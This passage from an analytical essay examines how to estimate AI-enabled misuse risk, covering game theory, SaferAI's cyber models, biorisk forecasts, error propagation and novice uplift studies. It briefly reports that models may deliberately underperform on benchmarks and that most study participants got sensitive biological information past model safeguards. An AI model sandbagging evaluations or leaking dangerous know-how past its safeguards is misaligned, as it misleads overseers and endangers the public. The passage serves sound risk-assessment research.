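$$0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000 \text{ lives}$$

The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can find out, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can test both plans and prefers A if both would work. Their figures imply the following expected deaths:

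| Defence | Attacker can test neither plan | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

They recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. Here that is light protection against both plans, with at most 144,000 expected deaths. The defender gives up some protection against an attacker who can test neither plan to avoid much larger losses against one who can test both. The defender does not need to assign a probability to the attacker's research, but still has to know the two plans, their success rates and their death tolls.

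In the example, the chance of a successful attack is 72 per cent when the attacker can test both plans, compared with 60 per cent when the attacker can test neither. It is therefore doubtful that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both, as they conclude. Their reason is that an attacker who learns that neither plan would work gives up, but this only reduces the number of attempts.

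A large record of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox invent a history of more than 2,000 attacks in which some attackers were well trained and others were not:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

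B works about twice as well as A for both kinds of attacker, but A looks more dangerous in the bottom row, only because elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who has only that row will therefore defend against A. If the new defences push everyone towards B, the success rate within each group roughly doubles. An AI developer is in the same position if it knows how often each type of dangerous request gets past the safeguards, but not how skilled the people making the requests are.

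### The defence of probabilities

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Barry Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilities and challenged the committee's conclusion. As Brown and Cox quote them, they called expected consequences a "useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. They also argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, for natural hazards and engineered systems as much as for terrorism.

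This is close to Kaplan and Garrick's view of probability as a measure of someone's state of knowledge, and it answers part of the criticism. Analysts who learn that the defender has hardened route A can change their estimates. If they now give A a probability of 10 per cent and B 90 per cent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.46, which an event tree can calculate. The two-route example is an argument against keeping the probabilities fixed when the defences change, not against assigning probabilities to an attacker's choices at all.

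Ezell and colleagues also regarded the intelligence agencies as one of the best sources on how terrorists think, though incomplete, and wanted analysts to combine intelligence with other models of terrorist behaviour. In a later letter, Ezell said that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack. He complained that Brown and Cox had not proved with their "toy examples" that their own methods would work on problems of realistic size.

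Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. An analyst who has never heard of the elite attackers will misread the table above, even after thinking carefully about terrorists. Brown and Cox added that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. This is logically correct, and it refutes any claim that the formula always ranks risks correctly. But Ezell and colleagues had called the formula a first-order indicator, and a counterexample can't show how often such an indicator misleads in practice.

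The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can use decision trees or game trees to model what an attacker might learn. They object when experts skip this step and go straight to a probability. In its 2010 review of the department's risk analysis, the National Research Council also found it reasonable to break risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence. It described risk as a function of the three, a weaker claim than calling it their product, because a function can allow threat to change when vulnerability does.

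The remaining question, how much experts can revise, is largely practical. The calculation for one agent could involve more than 5,000 distinct probabilities, by the National Academies committee's count. Experts would have to reconsider many of them consistently for every defence the government might buy. This is easy when there are only two routes, and a single expert might do it better than a model. But a model that derives the attackers' choices from their aims has a clear advantage once there are thousands of branches, provided it has those aims roughly right.

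### Game theory

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The committee recommended several models of this general kind in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment and Adding Risk Management*. In one of them, of which Brown was a co-author, the defender first invests in defences $d$, the attacker observes them and chooses an attack $a$, and the defender then limits the damage with a response $m$ that the earlier investment has made possible. If $D$ is the damage before the response and $M$ is the damage that the response prevents, the defender solves

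$$\min_d \; \max_a \; \min_m \; \left( D_{d,a} - M_{d,a,m} \right)$$

In the two-route example, with no response to consider, the defender finds the attacker's best reply to each defence and chooses the defence for which that reply does least harm. If the defender hardens route A, the attacker's best reply is to attack route B, which succeeds half the time. If the defender protects both routes, an attack on either succeeds 30 per cent of the time, so protecting both is better. The attack probabilities are outputs of the calculation, as the committee wanted.

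Sometimes the defender can hide which route is hardened. Suppose the budget covers hardening only one route, and the defender picks it by a secret coin toss. Whichever route the attacker uses, the attack's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.30. For the defender, that is as good as protecting both routes and much better than openly hardening A.

This figure holds whatever the attacker wants or believes, as long as the success rates are correct and there is no third route. Predicting what the attacker will do requires more assumptions. Standard game theory assumes common knowledge, which means that both sides know the available moves and payoffs, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Games that allow players to be unsure of each other's aims usually still assume that everyone starts with the same probabilities for those aims. A government and a secret group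 planning an attack are unlikely to share those probabilities.

The committee avoided some of this by assuming that the attacker wants exactly what the defender wants to prevent. It cited evidence that al-Qaeda wanted to do as much damage as possible, and argued that an attacker with other aims would do less harm than the model predicts. That is true for a given set of defences, but a defender who prepares only for the worst may spend heavily on attacks that nobody intends. The Rajneeshees, for example, wanted to keep voters at home, so a model that assumes attackers maximize deaths would have predicted their actions poorly.

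### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption of common knowledge. The analyst works for one side, usually the defender, and models the attacker's decision as the attacker would see it. Since the defender doesn't know the attacker's aims and beliefs, the analyst gives each a probability distribution and works out the attacker's best choice for each combination. The estimated probability of an attack is the total probability of the combinations that make it the attacker's best choice.

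In the two-route example, let success by route B be worth 1 to the attacker and success by route A be worth $v$. The value of $v$ might be high if A leads to a more symbolic target, or low if using it requires trusting a stranger. An attacker who believes that A succeeds with probability $q$ will choose A when

$$v \times q > 1 \times 0.5$$

Before the defender hardens A, $q$ is 0.5, so the attacker chooses A whenever $v$ is above 1. The original estimate of 80 per cent for route A therefore amounts to an 80 per cent chance that $v$ is above 1. Once A is hardened, an attacker who notices will set $q$ at 0.1 and choose A only if $v$ is above 5. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of that and, independently, a 70 per cent chance that the attacker notices the change. There are then four possibilities:

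| Attacker | Probability | Route | Chance of success | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't notice, prefers A | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | A | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| Doesn't notice, prefers B | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | B | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| Notices, still uses A | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | A | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| Notices, uses B | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | B | 0.5 | 0.315 |

The contributions add up to 0.376. Hardening A helps, but far less than you would expect from the fixed-probability figure of 0.18. Protecting both routes is the better plan because it would still give 0.30.

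The 70 per cent is a guess, and the result depends on it. If the attacker notices with probability $n$, hardening A leaves a risk of $0.18 + 0.28n$, which is below 0.30 only when $n$ is less than about 43 per cent. The defender therefore needs only enough evidence to judge whether $n$ is above or below 43 per cent, which should be easy when the government has announced the defence in public.

The distribution for $v$ is still a judgement, much as the original 80 per cent was. But the estimated choice now changes with the defence, so the analyst doesn't have to go back to the experts each time. An attacker may also suspect that the visible defences on A are a bluff, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects. This reasoning could continue indefinitely, so in practice the analyst follows it for a step or two and then relies on judgement.

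### Missing inputs and missing tests

All these methods need a list of possible attacks, with the success rate and harm of each under every defence. An event tree also needs a probability for every choice the attacker makes. Game theory needs the attacker's aims and, to make predictions, assumptions about what each side knows. Adversarial risk analysis replaces known aims and beliefs with probability distributions, which someone has to supply. Robust optimization can use a range of attack probabilities instead of exact values, but the answer depends on the width of the range. None of these methods protects a defender whose list omits the attacker's best option.

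There have been too few biological attacks to validate any of these methods on the events that matter most. Brown and Cox say nobody has shown that probabilistic assessments based on expert judgement predict terrorism risk. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, which in their summary found experts slightly less useful than random guesses at predicting what other nations, fighters and leaders would do. Ezell pointed to a US military research programme for predicting political crises, which had set a standard of 80 per cent accuracy. Brown and Cox replied by citing an evaluation of that programme, which found that a simple model could come close to the standard largely by assuming that whatever was happening would continue. Such a model misses the start and end of every conflict, and it would miss a first catastrophic attack for the same reason.

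The alternatives have no better record of prediction. By 2008, the group behind the defender–attacker model had built more than a hundred prototypes. These show that analysts can solve the equations, but not that attackers behave as the equations assume. The National Academies committee warned that each of its proposed approaches might be inadequate alone. It also did not know whether the game-theoretic version would run fast enough on problems of realistic size.

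The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to beat the defences. This is fairly cheap and can reveal an attack that the analysts had left off their list. However, it does not estimate how likely anyone is to try the attack, and the committee noted that it does not directly help to choose between kinds of defence.

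## Can the risk be estimated from its parts?

The rate of catastrophic misuse can't be estimated from past attacks, but some of the factors that determine it may be easier to estimate. Nobody has observed an AI-assisted epidemic, but there are records of how many people have studied biology and how far outbreaks spread.

The most detailed method for estimating AI risk from such terms comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Murray and colleagues built it around their risk equation and have tested it most thoroughly on cybercrime.

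### SaferAI's six steps

The analyst first chooses scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a type of attack. For example, a criminal gang might attack a small company with ransomware, which locks the company's files until the company pays. Murray and colleagues got 560 combinations from standard lists of actors, targets and attacks. They discarded unrealistic ones, such as amateur hackers breaking into well-guarded defence systems, and favoured attacks that have been common in the past. They accept that this leaves out novel attacks, but think these are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is plausible for ordinary cybercrime, but leaving out novel attacks is a serious gap when estimating the risk of catastrophic misuse, which has no past examples.

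The analyst then describes each scenario with four parameters: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, the analyst usually splits the attack into stages, estimates the chance that each works if the earlier ones have, and multiplies the results, as in an event tree. If an attacker can try several routes to the same stage, the analyst instead calculates the chance that at least one works. For two independent ways into a company's network, with chances of 20 and 30 per cent, this is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44 per cent.

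Small stages are easier to estimate than a whole attack, and they show where attacks tend to fail. But to divide an attack into stages, the analyst has to specify a route, and real attackers may take a different one that an expert judging the attack as a whole would have allowed for. Murray and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that no attack succeeds by a route missing from the model, which lowers their estimates.

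The analyst then uses historical rates and case studies to estimate a baseline, the risk if attackers had no useful AI. An outside expert reviews the figures. To test this review, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data, and a plausible wrong figure would be harder to spot than a deliberate falsehood.

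The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI model can do. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, because anyone can run them cheaply on each new model. Trials that compare people working with and without AI are more informative but expensive, and they go out of date quickly. For cybercrime, the indicators are Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.

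To estimate uplift, the analyst asks experts what value each parameter would take at different levels of benchmark performance. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given task were the hardest its AI could reliably solve. Asking this about roughly five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve relating benchmark performance to the parameter. A developer can then run the benchmark on a new model and read the estimate off the curve without consulting the experts again.

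That convenience depends entirely on the curve, which rests on the experts' judgement alone because no data link benchmark scores to the success of real attacks.

The last step is to combine the estimates into a distribution of total risk.

### How experts' answers become a distribution

SaferAI collects the estimates from experts using a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first studies the question and answers it alone. The experts then discuss their answers and reasons with a facilitator and give a second set of estimates, which the analyst combines.

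For each question, an expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two. An expert might answer "5 per cent, 40 per cent, 15 per cent, and I'm 80 per cent sure". People tend to be overconfident when asked directly for a 90 per cent range. Letting them choose the range before stating their confidence in it is supposed to reduce this.

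A single model can take up to a month of part-time work. One model, of ransomware attacks on small companies, has ten parameters that experts must assess at five levels of AI capability, so each expert answers 50 questions per round. To save effort, SaferAI skips any stage that already succeeds at least 85 per cent of the time, since AI could multiply its success rate by no more than 1.18.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the experts' answers. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. Repeating this many times produces a distribution from which the analyst can read, for example, the chance that the expected annual loss exceeds a billion dollars.

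The simulation draws all the values in one round from the same expert because an expert's estimates may be related. Someone who expects AI to attract many new criminals may also expect it to make each attack more likely to work. Pairing that person's number of criminals with a sceptic's success rate would partly average out their disagreement and make the total look more certain than it is.

The distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. Catastrophic misuse consists almost entirely of rare, enormous losses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total when such losses account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling them separately.

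### Nine models of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of them. It rose most for amateur phishing, because AI can write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more, and no single parameter explained most of the increase.

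In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. One reason given was that current AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. The other was an artefact of the method. The baseline ranges were skewed by a small chance of very large values, but the ranges for attackers with AI were often narrower and more symmetrical. For example, if an attack normally costs the victim $1 million but has a 5 per cent chance of costing $100 million, the average cost is nearly $6 million. If an estimator then puts the cost of an attack with AI at about $1.2 million and forgets the rare disaster, the estimated average falls by 80 per cent, even though the typical attack has become more expensive.

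The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI, without working safeguards, and that defenders don't respond. If defenders adopt AI too, these estimates could be too high.

Only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware against small companies, used human experts' estimates of uplift. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently overlooking it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group's average and the width of that expert's range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so the experts who disagreed most with the group were not reliably the least confident.

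For the other eight models, the uplift estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five imaginary cybersecurity experts. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues compared the language model's estimates for the ransomware risk model with those of the human panel. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminals or the damage per attack, were as much as 70 per cent lower. These errors compound when the estimates are multiplied. If all three quantities were 70 per cent too low, their product would be too low by a factor of 37. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in some comparisons more than ten times as large as the language model's.

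The language model sometimes gave a lower uplift for a more capable AI, which makes no sense if the more capable AI can do everything the other can. The language model's five characters also agreed with one another more than the humans did. A second round of estimates did not noticeably improve the results.

Agreement among language models is poor evidence that they are right. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an average probability of 10.2 per cent across 241 language models at default settings, with the middle 90 per cent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Human experts show no such consensus. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones. They may have learned more about the risk, but they may also have learned the same popular figure from similar training text. An analyst who treats each model as an independent expert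 would become more confident in the estimate either way.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers in decisions and describe the results as illustrations of what such models could provide. They think the comparisons may already help to set priorities. Limiting the use of the results to comparisons is sensible, but the espionage result shows that even the direction of a comparison can depend on how an estimator sets a range.

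### Expert forecasts of biological risk

The best-known estimates for biology come from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are general forecasters with strong records in predicting world events. Of the experts, 27 had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

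The researchers asked for the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then asked how the answer would change if AI reached various capabilities, and if governments and companies took certain precautions. The median expert's answers were:

| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
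| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

On these figures, the precautions would remove nearly 90 per cent of the increase. They included keeping AI models proprietary, protecting them against attempts to get round their safeguards, and requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. The median superforecaster gave similar answers about the effect of AI.

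Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them in April 2025. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a risk of 1.5 per cent.

A later survey suggests that forecasters didn't read them that way. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely an outbreak causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. The median estimate was again 0.3 per cent, although AI had passed the virology test months earlier.

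The second group and the event were both different, so a direct comparison is unsafe. Another possible explanation is that people asked in advance to suppose that AI beats leading virologists imagine an AI that is powerful in many other ways. When a real model passes the test, people can see what else it can and can't do, and the result may worry them less. A conditional forecast therefore can't be used to raise the official risk to 1.5 per cent automatically on the day a model passes.

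The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. In the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at or below 0.005 per cent, and another quarter put it at or above 1 per cent. These two figures differ by a factor of 200. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, they correspond to 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. A government could reasonably treat the risk as minor at the lower figure and major at the higher one.

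"Human-caused" is also broader than misuse, because Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, as well as deliberate ones. Two forecasters could therefore agree on 0.3 per cent even if one is thinking mainly of accidents and the other of attacks.

### A model of a lone attacker

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated biological risk from its parts. He considered only individuals or very small groups who try to cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. His model has six parameters: how many people have various levels of scientific training, what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would catch or stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to start an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

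He estimated a 0.15 per cent chance each year that such an attack causes an epidemic, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. He then supposed that AI enabled another 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and could also help plan an attack. Without further precautions, the estimated annual probability rose to 1.0 per cent, with a range of 0.15 to 13 per cent. Expected deaths rose from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

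Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with a median of 0.1 per cent without the AI capabilities and 0.6 per cent with them. This is close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had seen his analysis, which may have drawn their answers towards his. The rough agreement with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is not fully independent either, because Righetti co-wrote that survey and used data from a forecasting survey in his own work. Two analysts can also reach very different conclusions with similar models, as Righetti says Matthew Bunn and John Mueller did on nuclear terrorism.

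Righetti and John Halstead have made a similar assessment of AI-enabled computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine on their own. A worm can do great damage in a single incident, so it is closer to catastrophic misuse than most of SaferAI's cyber scenarios.

### How errors multiply

A product of uncertain terms is usually more uncertain than any one of them. The risk estimate for the invented attack introduced at the start has four terms: 20 groups, one attempt per group every ten years, a success rate of one in a thousand, and 50,000 deaths per success. Their product is 100 expected deaths a year.

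Now suppose each figure is only a median estimate, with a 90 per cent interval spanning a factor of ten. For the number of groups, that interval is about 6 to 63. Suppose too that each error is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms. On a scale where each factor of ten counts as one unit, the interval for each term is one unit wide. If the four errors are independent, some will usually cancel others, and the width of the total is

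$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} = 2$$

Two units are a factor of 100, so the interval runs from 10 to 1,000 deaths a year.

If the errors are fully correlated, they don't cancel. Whenever one term is too low, the other three are too low to the same degree, so the widths add up to four units, a factor of 10,000.

Correlation between the terms also raises the mean. For a lognormal quantity, the mean is the median multiplied by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. A term whose 90 per cent interval spans a factor of ten has a $\sigma$ of 0.70. If four such terms are independent, their product has a $\sigma^2$ of 4 × 0.49, or 1.96, and its mean is about 2.7 times its median. If they are fully correlated, the product has a $\sigma$ of 4 × 0.70, or 2.8, and its mean is about 50 times its median.

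| Errors in the four terms | Median deaths a year | 90 per cent interval | Mean deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10–1,000 | about 270 |
| Fully correlated | 100 | 1–10,000 | about 5,000 |

An analyst who multiplies four best guesses gets 100, but the expected harm is 270 or 5,000, depending on how the errors in those guesses are related. Expected harm is a mean, so it is raised by the small chance that the true figure is far above the best guess. Nobody asked the experts how the errors are related, although the mean depends heavily on it.

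Real errors lie somewhere between these extremes, but there are good reasons to expect some correlation. Someone who overestimates AI is likely to overestimate it at every stage of an attack. Better odds of success would also attract more attackers, an effect that Murray and colleagues leave out of their model. They note that a benchmark can understate an AI's capabilities because testers didn't elicit its best performance or because the AI deliberately performed badly. Either would lower the risk estimates in every scenario, and Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh the uncertainty in any other parameter.

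Righetti's ranges are about as wide as this arithmetic suggests. The top of his interval for the yearly probability is 70 times the bottom without the AI capabilities and nearly 90 times with them. When he includes the number of deaths, these ratios rise to about 240 and 250. His central figures are medians, and if the distributions are roughly lognormal, the means would be around four times as high.

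The width of the range matters when someone compares the estimate with a limit. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year at about $100 billion, which is where OpenAI's safety framework sets the limit for severe harm. At the same value per death, the range for total deaths with AI runs from about $10 billion to $2.5 trillion, so the evidence is compatible with a risk ten times smaller than the limit or 25 times larger.

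Errors in the terms affect ratios less than absolute estimates. If AI changes only the number of groups and the success rate, errors in the other two terms cancel when the analyst divides the new risk by the old. If the two multipliers for AI's effect each have a tenfold interval and independent errors, the interval for the ratio spans a factor of about 26 instead of 100. This is still wide, but it helps explain why these models are more defensible when used for comparisons.

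### Which parts can anyone check?

Researchers can find some errors in a cyber model by comparing its predictions with what happens. One of SaferAI's models predicts that gangs will carry out many more ransomware attacks once AI can solve all the tasks in BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice, so they would have reason to revise the model if it didn't appear. They also plan to publish predictions of trial results before the trials take place.

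The data are still poor. Criminals don't publish their failures, victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, and different sources give very different values for the same statistic. Attackers also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to lock victims' files as well as steal their data, but now mostly just steals data. A change in the number of attacks is hard to attribute to AI when models, criminals and defences are all changing at the same time. Even so, analysts can compare the forecast with thousands of incidents a year.

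This check is weakest for the cyberattacks that matter most here. An accurate forecast of ransomware losses would show that experts can judge how AI helps ordinary criminals, but it would be much weaker evidence that they can judge the risk of an attack on a large power station, which is rare and probably involves different people with different aims. When a kind of attack has never happened, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any estimate of AI's effect still gives zero. Murray and colleagues recognise this problem and say that entirely new kinds of attack need another approach.

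In biology, researchers can check some intermediate steps but almost never the final result. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the outcome of a laboratory trial in which novices attempted three basic tasks, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete all three tasks, but only 5 per cent did. Virologists, who knew most about the work, predicted 40 per cent, while superforecasters predicted 16 per cent. There were few forecasters, so the size of the gap between virologists and superforecasters is uncertain, but knowing the subject clearly didn't guarantee a good estimate.

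Experts had expected AI to pass the written virology test later than it did, and here they overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. No simple correction, such as doubling every expert estimate, would have fixed both errors.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak. Nine raised them, 26 lowered them and 30 left them unchanged, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. A small revision may be right, since the trial concerned novices and the forecast also covers accidents and attacks by trained scientists. But the forecasters had been wrong about the trial by a factor of five, and nobody can tell whether their outbreak estimates are as far off.

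Their estimates also moved much closer together. They had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some of this agreement may reflect conformity.

Further trials could narrow the estimate of how many people can make a virus with help from AI, but they can't measure how many would want to. Righetti's model also depends on that second figure. In the model, it is between about one and 30 people in every 100 million a year without AI, depending on their training. If this figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the model's risk estimate will be too, however good the laboratory evidence is.

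### The nuclear precedent

SaferAI's researchers point to nuclear power as an industry that moved from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment. The turning point was the *Reactor Safety Study*, known as WASH-1400, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. His team used event trees and records of failures in pumps, valves and other parts to estimate that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The study's summary compared the danger to the public with that from falling meteorites.

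In 1978, a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The group also said the summary described the study poorly, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

Lewis's group nevertheless thought the method valuable and wanted regulators to use it more. Regulators had focused on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. Two months after the commission withdrew its endorsement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. The study had drawn attention to the right kind of accident, although its risk totals were unreliable.

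A model of AI misuse could be useful in the same way. If a stage of an attack already succeeds 90 per cent of the time, AI can raise its success rate by a factor of only about 1.1, but if it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, AI could raise the rate by a factor of up to 100. An analyst therefore needs only a rough idea of which stages are hard to find where AI could make the most difference. An error in the estimated number of attackers would change the total risk but not that finding. Murray and colleagues also argue that numbers help experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may not realise that their estimates differ by a factor of 200.

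We should expect less from such models than from their nuclear counterparts, for two reasons. Rasmussen's team could count how often valves stuck, but most stages of a biological attack have no comparable record. Attackers, unlike valves, may also adapt by avoiding whichever stage the defender has made harder. SaferAI's first results don't give a consistent list of weak points either. Getting into the victim's network was among the stages where AI helped most in many scenarios, but in others AI seemed to make it harder, possibly because the language model gave narrow ranges.

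The totals are most open to the charge of false precision. Publishing a range reduces the problem, but readers tend to remember the central figure. Righetti's "0.15 to 1.0 per cent" is easier to repeat than two overlapping intervals, each with an upper end at least 70 times its lower end. A developer could justifiably use his model to decide which assumption to test next, or to see that help for people with modest training matters more than help for the few who are already expert. But the developer couldn't use the central figure to show that a release meets a limit of 1 per cent a year.

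## Do capability tests and human trials measure the risk?

SaferAI's method asks experts to convert a benchmark score into an estimate of risk. Researchers can study some of the steps between the two by experiment. If a new model answers virology questions better than the last one, that improvement can be lost at any of several steps before it contributes to a catastrophe. The answers have to help a real person, and the help has to be enough for that person to complete a whole project. Someone who can complete it then has to attempt an attack, and the attack has to cause mass harm.

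*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence about malicious use into three stages. Plausibility is whether anyone can get a system to do the harmful thing even once. Performance is how well the system does it compared with other methods, and at what cost. Observed use is whether people use the system for that purpose in practice.

Testers can study plausibility and performance before a release. One dangerous answer proves that the model can give it, but a failure to get one may only mean that the tester worded the request badly. Goldstein and Sastry mention research in which models did better on a task when the request began with "Take a deep breath". They suggest a safety margin, so that a misuse counts as plausible if the model comes close enough for later improvements to make up the difference.

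### Validity and reliability

Some developers use test results to assign a model a safety level, with stricter protection required at each higher level. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines the first version of such a policy, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Kasirzadeh treats the level as a measurement of something nobody can observe directly, like a prisoner's risk of reoffending, which officials estimate from criminal history and drug use. Such a measurement is valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if different evaluators get the same result.

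A test can be reliable without being valid. Two laboratories might give the same model the same multiple-choice test and get identical scores every time, but the test is still a poor measure of risk if models with higher scores aren't more useful to an attacker.

Several of Kasirzadeh's objections concern validity. The policy rated one model at a time, although an attacker can combine several models that each fall below the threshold. It counted only devastation "directly caused" by a model, which leaves out cases where AI is one cause among several. It also relied on red teaming, whose results depend on the testers' skill and imagination. The policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and she objects that nobody had justified those figures. A company might argue for higher ones to keep its own model at a lower level.

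She also points out that the levels are only a ranking, so an analyst can't multiply a level by anything or compare it with a limit on expected deaths. That version of the policy is no longer in force, but her objection applies to any scheme that sorts models into levels.

### From good answers to a helped novice

The virology test that OpenAI's o3 passed in 2025 has 322 troubleshooting questions. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts who took parts of it averaged 22 per cent, while recent models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. Biology novices with AI help scored 28 per cent. The novices had used older models, which explains some of the gap, but a model's score when working alone doesn't measure how well a person would do with its help.

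The 28 per cent comes from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. ("LLM" stands for large language model, and "in silico" means on a computer.) They gave 57 novices difficult biological problems from eight sets, some with access to several AI models and some with only the internet. Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.6 to 6.9. They also beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, while the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, so that comparison may overstate the novices' ability.

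The models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests the novices weren't using the models' full capabilities. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study also offered participants several models at once, which made it closer to the kind of attack Kasirzadeh had in mind than a test of a single model is.

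These results are fairly good evidence that AI helps beginners answer hard biological questions, but they don't show that it helps them act on the answers. Scale AI, the company whose researchers led the study, notes that people would still have to put the knowledge into practice.

Developers have run similar tests on their own models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude 4 gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. In a 2026 Anthropic test, biologists with doctorates scored 64 per cent on such planning tasks with AI and 37 per cent with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully workable. In a 2024 RAND exercise, plans made with AI did not differ significantly from those made without it, but the models used are now several generations old.

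Grading a written plan for completeness and accuracy can overstate the danger it poses, because a person trying to carry it out may fail at a step that looked trivial on paper.

### A trial in a real laboratory

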